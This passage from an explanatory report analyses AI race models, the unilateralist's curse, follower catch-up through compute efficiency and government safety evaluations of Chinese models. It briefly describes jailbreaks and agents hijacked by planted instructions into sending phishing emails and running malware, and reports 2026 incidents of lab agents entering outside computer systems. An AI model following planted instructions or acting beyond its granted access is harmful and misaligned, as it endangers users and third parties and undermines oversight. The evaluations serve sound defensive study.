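- product: s = 2(2 − e)/(em)

As µ approaches 0 and the differences between developers become small, the first two match the published formulas for developers who don't know any developer's capabilities.

The table gives the safety level and, in brackets, the risk of disaster for m = 5 and γ = 0.5.

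| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 0.80 (20%) | 0.44 (56%) | 0.40 (60%) |
| Average | 0.60 (40%) | 0.24 (76%) | 0.20 (80%) |
| Product | 1.00 (0%) | 0.49 (76%) | 0.40 (84%) |

At e = 0.9, the average and the product both give a risk of 76%, but for opposite reasons. Under the average, each developer gets less of the benefit of its own care (the public-good effect), so it cuts its safety level from 0.44 to 0.24. This cut causes the whole increase in risk, which would have stayed at 56% if both developers had kept their safety level at 0.44.

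When overall safety is the product of the two developers' safety levels, a developer's care has its full effect whether the developer wins or loses. If it wins, it has the same reason to be careful as before. If it loses, it now has a small additional reason, because its own system could destroy the payoff of 0.1 that it still has. Its safety level rises from 0.44 to 0.49, but two systems can now fail. Without the extra care, the risk of disaster would have been 80%.

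The remedies therefore differ too. Under the product, if both developers had already chosen their safety levels, preventing the loser's deployment would reduce the risk from 76% to 51%. Under the average, the loser's deployment adds no separate risk that could be removed, so the risk falls only if the developers become more careful.

Counting the loser's system can make the race less dangerous. At an enmity of 0.5, the loser keeps half the value of winning as long as nothing goes wrong, and under the product this is enough for both developers to take full precautions. With m = 5, the winner-only rule and the product both lead to full precautions up to an enmity of 0.4, and the product gives the lower risk between 0.4 and about 0.69. The risk is lower only if developers expect, while they are still racing, that they will deploy even if they lose and that their own system could then cause the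 disaster. A developer that thinks only about winning would take the precautions it would choose under the winner-only rule and then deploy anyway, which at an enmity of 0.5 would give a risk of 36%.

Under the product, a rival's safety level affects how careful a developer chooses to be only through the contest. A careless rival lowers the benefit of the developer's own care, because a disaster may happen anyway, but it lowers the value of winning in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. The exception is a rival that takes no precautions at all. Disaster is then certain, so the developer has no reason to be careful either. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both developers to take no precautions, but if either took even slight precautions, the other would again have a reason to be careful.

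Under the weakest link, any common safety level from 0 to 0.49 is an equilibrium when e = 0.9 and m = 5. The safest equilibrium has a 51% risk of disaster, but two developers that expect each other to be reckless can remain at a much lower safety level. If either developer raised its level alone, it would lower its chance of winning without protecting anyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds, more bleakly, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a developer deploys or waits. The risk enters every developer's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a developer compares the two options. It does not cancel out in the game above, because each developer can reduce the risk through its own precautions.

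Total risk rises with the number of developers. With three equal developers at e = 0.9 and m = 5, the same calculation gives a safety level of 0.40 for each developer and a total risk of 94%. The total would be lower if failures had shared causes, or if a loser used the time after the race to make its system safer.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

So far, we have assumed that every developer with a system deploys it. A developer could instead hold back a system it considers too dangerous. But if many developers have similar systems, the most optimistic of them decides whether anybody uses one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

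In their model, each of N agents can take an action that affects everybody, and all of them want what is best for everybody. Nobody knows the action's true value, V. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above 0. If V is negative and each agent has a probability p of wrongly estimating it as positive, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. This happens even though no agent is biased or selfish, because the action is taken whenever the highest estimate is positive. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to move further above the true value, even though the average estimate becomes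 more accurate.

The formula is the same as for independent deployments, but p is now the probability of a mistaken judgement rather than of a failing system. The curse is most serious when a single use does nearly all the harm, as when someone publishes a secret. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The curse is less serious when each use carries a separate small risk. If ten developers each have a 16% chance of deploying a system with a 5% risk of disaster, the total risk is about 8%, compared with 40% if all ten deploy.

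Competition makes the problem worse. AI Safety Fundamentals points out that a developer that deploys first by cutting corners gets all the benefits of its deployment but bears only a small part of the added global risk. It will therefore estimate that deploying is better for itself than for everybody. Relying on the same safety tests reduces the problem, because developers will then share errors, so their estimates will be closer together and the highest will be less extreme. But if those tests miss a danger, all the developers will miss it.

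Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a vote or follow an existing institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until they met in February 1975. Agents who can't communicate could instead demand a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from 0 for one agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. All these remedies assume that the agents want the same thing. Developers with high enmity don't, so a developer that raised its own threshold might only let a rival that hadn't take the prize.

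Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that people who acted alone have done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction. History is also weak evidence about disasters that nobody survives, because no historian could have recorded one.

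The developer most optimistic about safety may not be the most capable one. If the leader builds a dangerous system and decides not to use it, each follower that later builds a similar system faces the same decision. If nine followers each have an independent 16% chance of misjudging the danger and deploying, the chance that at least one deploys is 79%.

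## When a follower deploys before its system is safe

A developer may deploy too early because it misjudges the danger. If it is losing a race, it may also do so knowingly, because waiting would let its rival win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model this gamble in a working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the model, two states race for a risky technology, such as an AI weapon, and either can cause a disaster that harms both. The race lasts for many periods, so a state worried about safety can wait and learn more before it deploys.

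### How the game works

Each developer has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, both developers see both levels and then choose at the same time between three options:

- wait
- deploy fully, using the most capable version that its knowledge allows
- deploy partially, using a less capable version that it understands better and that is therefore safer.

A developer at level 1 can only wait or deploy fully, because it has no weaker version to fall back on.

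Deploying means building the technology and trying to use it to gain a lasting military or political advantage. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail without lasting harm. A more capable version is more likely to win, but the risk of disaster depends only on how far the developer stays below the limit of its knowledge. Full deployment is therefore equally risky at levels 1 and 2.

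If both developers deploy in the same period, the more capable version takes effect first, or the order is random if they are equally capable. The second version takes effect only if the first fails harmlessly. If nobody wins and there is no disaster, the game continues, and each developer below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A developer at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk.

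The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but both get −1 if there is a disaster. These are the payoffs of the 2013 model with 1 subtracted from each, so e still represents enmity. Stafford and colleagues assume e is below 1, which means both developers would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified version of the follower's decision shows when it would gamble anyway. Suppose that a follower is certain to lose unless it deploys now. If it deploys, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise it loses, as it would have done by waiting. Winning improves its payoff by e, and a disaster worsens it by 1 − e, so it gains on average if

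w × e > d × (1 − e)

With a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster, the follower deploys if enmity is above about 0.79, even though disaster is almost four times as likely as winning. In the full game, the follower also has a reason to wait, because it might catch up later.

### Which followers gamble

Stafford and colleagues compare a race with the leader at level 2 and the follower at level 1 to a race with both at level 2. They find that the follower waits to deploy if enmity is moderate or if its system has little chance of winning. Such a follower deploys only if it catches up, which raises the risk of disaster because two developers are then deploying instead of one.

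A follower with high enmity and a fairly capable system deploys immediately, accepting the full risk. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is close enough to win, but only by cutting a corner. If the follower caught up, it could get the same capability from a version it understood better and would have a fair chance of winning without a gamble, so in this case catching up lowers the risk.

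The difference can be large. In one of their illustrations, full deployment has an 11% risk of disaster per attempt, partial deployment has a 1% risk, and each developer has only a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. If we also assume that the follower's system has a 3% chance of winning per attempt, solving the game gives these risks of disaster over the whole race:

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
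|---|---|---|
| What the follower does while it is behind | waits | deploys fully |
| Risk starting with the follower behind | 6.7% | 41% |
| Risk starting with the two level | 6.8% | 6.8% |

In both columns, the leader deploys partially, and both developers do so when neither is ahead. Nearly all of the difference between 6.7% and 41% therefore comes from the follower's deployments.

A follower deploys before its system is safe only if enmity is high and the system has a realistic chance of winning. The result also requires the risk of full deployment to be high enough that developers who are tied won't deploy fully, but low enough that a desperate follower will.

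A follower that gambles on an unsafe system can also make the leader less careful. If the follower is likely to cause a disaster soon, the leader has a reason to deploy a more capable version and end the race first. The leader loses this reason in a variant where a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, but the follower still gambles under similar conditions. The main results also hold with more than two developers and change little if level 3 is not perfectly safe. With three developers and intermediate values of enmity and capability, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one follower.

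Close races are the most dangerous in the 2013 model, and also in Stafford and colleagues' model unless the follower is very hostile and has a real chance of winning. In the 2013 model, a follower that narrows the gap makes the leader less careful but adds no danger of its own. Stafford and colleagues let the follower deploy while it is behind, and they assume that it learns to be safer as it catches up.

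It would be risky to rely on this result as a reason to help a follower catch up. A follower that starts far behind becomes dangerous when its system gets good enough to be worth a gamble, and becomes safer only when it is close to the leader. Stafford and colleagues say that outsiders might reduce the risk by helping a frustrated follower draw level, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. But they caution against applying this too generally, and suggest that reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, may be more effective.

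The figures from Stafford and colleagues are also best cases, because when the game has several equilibria, they report the one with the lowest risk. Two states that do not trust each other might end up in a riskier one.

### When safer technology increases the danger

Making a technology safer can encourage people to use it more recklessly, an effect called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues find that this effect can be strong enough to raise the total risk.

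In their example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. Partial deployment has a 5% risk of disaster per attempt, and each developer has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level. They vary the risk of full deployment and find that behaviour in the safest equilibrium changes when that risk is about 17% and again when it is about 20%. The last column of the table comes from solving the game with their parameter values.

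| Risk of full deployment | Leader | Follower | Both, if the follower catches up | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | deploys fully | deploys fully | deploy fully | 17% |
| 18% | deploys partially | waits | deploy fully | 9% |
| 22% | waits | waits | deploy partially | 4% |

Above 17%, the follower finds deployment too dangerous and waits, so the leader can use its safer version. Above 20%, developers that are tied also prefer the safer version. The leader then has less to fear if the follower catches up, so it waits too, hoping to reach level 3 and win without any risk.

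Now suppose that safety research cuts the risk of full deployment from 22% to 16%. Both developers then deploy fully at once, and the overall risk rises from 4% to 17%. Further safety research would reduce the overall risk, because the developers are already as reckless as they can be. But even if full deployment became as safe as partial deployment, at 5%, the overall risk would be about 5%, which is still slightly higher than the 4% when full deployment was too dangerous to use.

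Developers that are more hostile to each other deploy fully at levels of risk that would deter less hostile ones. A safety improvement is then less likely to change their behaviour and more likely to reduce total risk. So risk compensation is mainly a problem among rivals that would otherwise have held back.

Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robots, partly for fear of mistakes that could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. A partial improvement in safety might persuade them that the weapons were safe enough to field while a substantial risk remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results can remove most of the risk. Researchers could also try to make the less capable version safer, so that states have a better alternative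 to the dangerous one.

The example depends on both developers knowing the risk accurately. If they believed full deployment had a 10% risk when it really had 22%, they would deploy fully, and research that revealed the true figure would make the race safer. The sudden jumps occur because the developers have only a few options. A developer that could choose any degree of caution would probably become reckless more gradually.

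### What happens after the first win

The game ends as soon as somebody wins or causes a disaster, so a follower can cause a disaster only before the leader has won. Stafford and colleagues state this explicitly. It follows from the prize being a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the winner stop its rival.

If the winner could not stop its rival, the rule for a desperate follower would also apply to the loser, with w as the loser's chance of overturning the winner's advantage. A hostile loser with a fair chance of doing so would have the same reason to gamble as before. A loser with no chance would gain nothing from an unsafe deployment, unless it could earn something by coming second.

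### An experiment on falling behind

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units of the experiment's currency, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

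A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would influence how often the player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. In a group added later, with a maximum of 10%, the figure was 64%.

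The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns that nobody predicted. The clearest pattern is imitation. In a regression without interaction terms, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Four of the main regressions include a player's position in the race, and only one shows a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. In that regression, each additional step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and the p-value of 0.048 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold. In the two simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly so. In the type of analysis that Domingos and Han preregistered,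 neither position (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last choice (p = 0.057) has a significant effect.

The experiment's rules also gave players who were behind an unusual reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a disaster caused by a follower harms both the follower and its rival. But a setback in the experiment never harmed the other player, so the results do not show how willing people are to endanger others to catch up. Domingos and Han list this focus on private risk among the study's limitations, along with how short and simple the race was.

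Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with AI models as players, in races of two to five. The seven models they tested responded differently to being ahead or behind, and the share of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. The study also found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Its choices therefore may not be a considered response to its position.

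### Whether real followers take less care

Tests of released models give some evidence about how careful real developers are. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The American models were more capable on almost every test, so DeepSeek was a follower in this comparison.

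When CAISI used a common jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, by giving them material containing malicious instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the American models. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails and ran malware.

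CAISI was not neutral. The government had told it to assess the models of America's "adversaries", and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This may have affected which tests CAISI chose and which results it emphasised, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a less consistent difference. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI's own automated hijacking attacks took more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious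 requests about hacking, even when CAISI used a jailbreak.

GLM-5.2 did much worse on other tests. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

GLM-5.2 did worse in an independent test by SaferAI, a non-profit, than in CAISI's. It refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. SaferAI's results may differ from CAISI's because of how the testers worded their requests. GLM-5.2 refused CAISI's requests when CAISI stated a malicious purpose, but helped with the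 same kind of work when it was presented as a technical task.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had a similar weakness. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI (2026) found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or break into systems. They also measured how much harm it could do in a simulated attack on a company's network with no active defenders. It got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

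A developer's lack of care matters more as its systems become more capable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are. The same applies to any follower, because a model that is a year behind the leader can still cause serious harm if the leader's model was already dangerous a year ago.

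A CNAS commentary published in August also describes the safeguards of Chinese models as consistently weak. That description fits the results for DeepSeek better than those for GLM-5.2, which resisted several kinds of attack. Chinese institutions do run safety tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a benchmark that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has run since April 2024 with the participation of an industry alliance. Such tests don't show that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones.

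These comparisons suggest that the Chinese followers have put weaker limits on misuse than the leading American companies, but they don't show that being behind is the reason. The followers also differ from the leaders in nationality, budget, and whether they release their weights. A company with less money might have weak safeguards even if it had no rival to catch. To isolate the effect of being behind, researchers would have to track the same developers over time and see whether they became less careful when they fell behind.

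GLM-5.2 fits the prediction that a follower becomes more careful as it catches up, since it was more capable and harder to attack than most other Chinese models. But this is one model, and Z.ai may have become better at training rather than more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* applies to states that deliberately gamble on a strategic advantage, which is a different decision from releasing a commercial model with weak safeguards.

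The rate at which a model refuses requests is also a poor measure of the safety level s in the race models. Refusals protect against misuse, but they reveal little about whether the model might pursue harmful aims of its own, or how well the developer supervises the systems it uses internally. They protect even less in open-weight models, because users who run the model themselves can remove the refusals. CAISI treats its results as showing only how easy a model is to misuse through prompts.

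The leading developers have also had failures of control. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside computer systems. These incidents show that the danger comes from whichever company is in front as well as from those behind it.

The number of incidents can't show which of these companies is the most careful, because nobody has adjusted it for exposure. A company that runs more agents, or gives them more access to the internet, has more opportunities for something to go wrong. If one company had three incidents in three million agent runs and another had one in 100,000, the second would have ten times the rate. A company that monitors its agents closely will also discover incidents that others miss. Some of the incidents involved the same outside testing firm, so a mistake in that firm's setup could have caused failures at several companies. Those cases would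 then be weaker evidence that each developer had been careless on its own.

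## How followers catch up by training their own systems

A follower can train its own system to match the leader's. The main cost is compute, the processing power of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so a developer that cannot afford to match a new system today may be able to in a few years on the same budget.

### Two effects of cheaper training

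Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how greater compute efficiency affects leaders and followers. A developer's money buys computation, which its algorithms turn into performance, and both steps become more efficient over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar bought from AI chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms reduced the amount needed. Training a model to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

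Cheaper training lets more developers afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and gives each developer more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first described the two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues applied them to compute.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two cannot afford. If X is dangerous, the large investor encounters the danger first, and the others encounter it later even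 if they never catch up. The number of possible deployers therefore keeps growing after the race is over.

The leading developer may not be the first to build a dangerous model if the danger comes from a specialised one. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Many developers could afford to build such a tool at about the same time.

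### How long a follower takes to reach the same capability

Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous capability today with k times as much training compute as the follower has. Suppose also that efficiency grows g-fold a year, so that after t years a given amount of compute does the work of gᵗ times as much today. The follower reaches the same capability when gᵗ = k, which gives

lag = ln k / ln g

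where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the lag in years.

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's, k | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits twice as long as one with a tenth, because each factor of ten in compute adds the same delay. At g = 3, a follower with half the leader's compute is less than eight months behind.

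The lag is different from the follower's distance behind the leader, so a widening lead is no evidence that the danger from followers is shrinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. Suppose the leader keeps to that trend, while a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and adds none. After 2.1 years at g = 3, the leader has nearly 300 times as much compute as the follower, but the follower has just reached the dangerous capability that the leader had at the start.

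The leader's growth does delay the follower's access to later capabilities. If the leader reaches a second dangerous capability after one year, it does so with 50 times the follower's compute, and the follower needs another 3.6 years to reach it.

Most followers' budgets also grow. If the follower's compute grows b-fold a year, the lag becomes ln k / (ln g + ln b). With k = 10 and g = 3, a follower that doubles its compute every year catches up in 1.3 years instead of 2.1, and one that increases its compute fivefold a year, as the leader does, catches up in about ten months. Cheaper chips also shorten the lag for a follower whose dollar budget is fixed. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, that follower's lag falls from 2.1 years to 1.6.

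The formula assumes that everybody can use an improvement as soon as anybody discovers it. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When methods are secret, improvements reach other companies through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs, and a year's delay in getting them adds a year to the lag.

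Besides compute, a follower needs skilled engineers to train at large scale, and some capabilities may depend on data that only one company has. The formula's result is therefore closer to a minimum for a follower that is short of engineers or data.

### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of g differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is an almost threefold fall each year. The estimate comes from fitting the models' results to a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. Added terms let each parameter and each piece of data count for more as the years pass. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model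 learns to predict text.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that progress can still be measured after models have mastered the older tests. The best models gained 0.55 points a year on this scale. To separate the effect of better software from that of more compute, the paper uses three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised a model's score by 0.168 points on average, while software improvements added 0.297 points a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

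This result depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The two older families imply rates of 4 and 5, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range for g is 1 to 50. At g = 1, efficiency does not improve, so a follower with a fixed budget never catches up.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper takes a score on an index of benchmarks, finds each model that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. The author's overall estimate is about 20-fold a year.

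*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* describes a comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba that supports a high estimate of the rate of progress. A small Qwen3 model outperformed a large Qwen2.5 model released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. However, this estimate rests on a single pair of models, chosen partly because both were unusually efficient.

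*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, reviews these estimates. Its author, who worked on the first two estimates, guesses 10-fold a year. The table shows what each estimate means for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a constant budget.

| Source | Growth in efficiency per year | Range | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
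| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | 2.1 (0.6–5.7) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 1.3 (0.6–never) |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 1.0 (0.6–3.3) |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 0.8 (0.4–3.3) |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the last two are 80% intervals that reflect an author's judgement. The range for the 2024 study comes from a later update that used more data.

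### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure is for catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. The other main estimates are meant to isolate how much software improves at the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because a follower already knows that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. The follower may also train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Ho and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled, while MIRI includes them, reasoning that followers will use whatever help they can get.

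Catch-up is the right measure for predicting when a follower will have a dangerous system. But if part of the speed comes from the leader's outputs, the higher figures overstate how fast a follower working alone would catch up, and a leader could slow followers down by restricting access to its models.

The studies also count different stages of training. The period MIRI covers includes the rise of reasoning models. Developers train these models further after pre-training, and the models work through a problem at length before answering. They reach high scores with little training compute but cost more to run. MIRI considers this a minor issue for catastrophic risk, because a single dangerous use of a model may be cheap. That is plausible for writing one cyberattack, but less plausible for replacing a large part of a workforce.

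Some of the measured progress may not be real. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so newer models may look more capable than they are. MIRI's method also selects the model with the lowest compute at each score, so one estimate that is far too low can determine the trend. Its results for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic argued that two unusually inefficient early models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high rates. The author repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median of 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated catch-up.

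The lower estimates have problems too. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. The Epoch AI post acknowledges an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) combines four earlier figures into a newer, lower estimate of about 2.5-fold growth a year. Its main source measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train one, so the estimate fits the lag formula less well. Overall, a lag of one to two years seems a reasonable guess for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, but the evidence is also consistent with six months or four years.

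### Smaller followers may benefit less

The formula uses one value of g for everybody, but large developers may gain more from new methods than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs, including the transformer that nearly all current language models use, at different amounts of compute. At 10¹⁵ operations, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ it was 26 times as efficient.

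The researchers estimate that a decade of progress had multiplied efficiency by thousands at the scale of leading models in 2023. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need nearly eight years to catch up. Any serious follower trains at a far larger scale, so its rate would be higher. The slower rate applies mainly to the bottom row of the lag table, where the individual with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute would probably wait much longer than the eight years shown for g = 3.

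The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated to models 100,000 times as large. They did not test improvements in data, which the Epoch AI post describes as a major source of recent progress. Nobody has shown whether better data helps small developers as much as large ones.

Companies near the front have much smaller compute gaps to close. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

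### Limits on a follower's compute

Governments can lengthen a follower's lag by restricting its access to chips, as the United States does with export controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. In the formula, halving a follower's compute adds ln 2 / ln g years to its lag, however much compute it started with. This is about eight months at g = 3 and three months at g = 16. Cutting its compute to a tenth adds 2.1 years at g = 3 and 0.8 years at g = 16. Controls therefore add the least delay if the high estimates of catch-up are right.

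Controls may also work by slowing the growth of a follower's compute. With k = 10 and g = 3, preventing a follower from doubling its compute each year delays it by about ten months. All these figures assume that the restriction reduces the compute available for training. A follower that smuggles chips, rents them abroad or makes its own loses less compute. A follower can also concentrate its remaining chips on one large model at the expense of its other work.

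DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. According to the Epoch AI post, this is less surprising if software improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation. Such cases show that a shortage of compute doesn't always keep a follower far behind. Chip controls may still have an effect, since DeepSeek might have been faster with more chips.

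Compute still matters after training, because it determines how many copies of a system a developer can run. A follower with few chips might match the leader's capability but be unable to run many copies. That shortage reduces dangers that grow with the number of copies, such as a large population of AI agents that nobody can control. It offers little protection if a few copies could do the damage, for example by designing a weapon.

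Pilz and colleagues see oversight of the largest computing clusters as a way to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". As efficiency improves, smaller clusters can reach the same capability, so a regulator with a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the followers. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the regulator would have to cut its threshold to a ninth of its original level within two years to keep covering that capability.

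### After the first transformative AI

All these estimates come from a period when people did most AI research. A leader with transformative AI could automate that research, and its progress might then accelerate. Tadepalli models when this acceleration would sustain itself without more chips or human researchers. AI would have to learn to do more research tasks and also do each task with less compute. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research. If AI only learned new tasks, the company would have to spread the same compute over more of them.

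He estimates that AI is taking over tasks fast enough, but that efficiency gains are close to the minimum needed. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the acceleration requires at least a doubling. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he says this figure should not be read as a probability. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow the process. It also leaves out AI that judges what to study better than any human researcher, which could speed it up.

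The Epoch AI post argues that a shortage of training compute would probably prevent an extreme acceleration. If new methods help mainly at large scale, a company must also train larger models to get the full benefit of automated research.

If progress accelerated inside one company, its lead over the followers would grow, perhaps enormously. The followers would still take just as long to reach the capability the leader had when the acceleration began, because that depends on their own compute and the methods available to them. The leader's extra progress would change that time only if some of it reached the followers, shortening the wait, or if the leader used its advantage to stop them.

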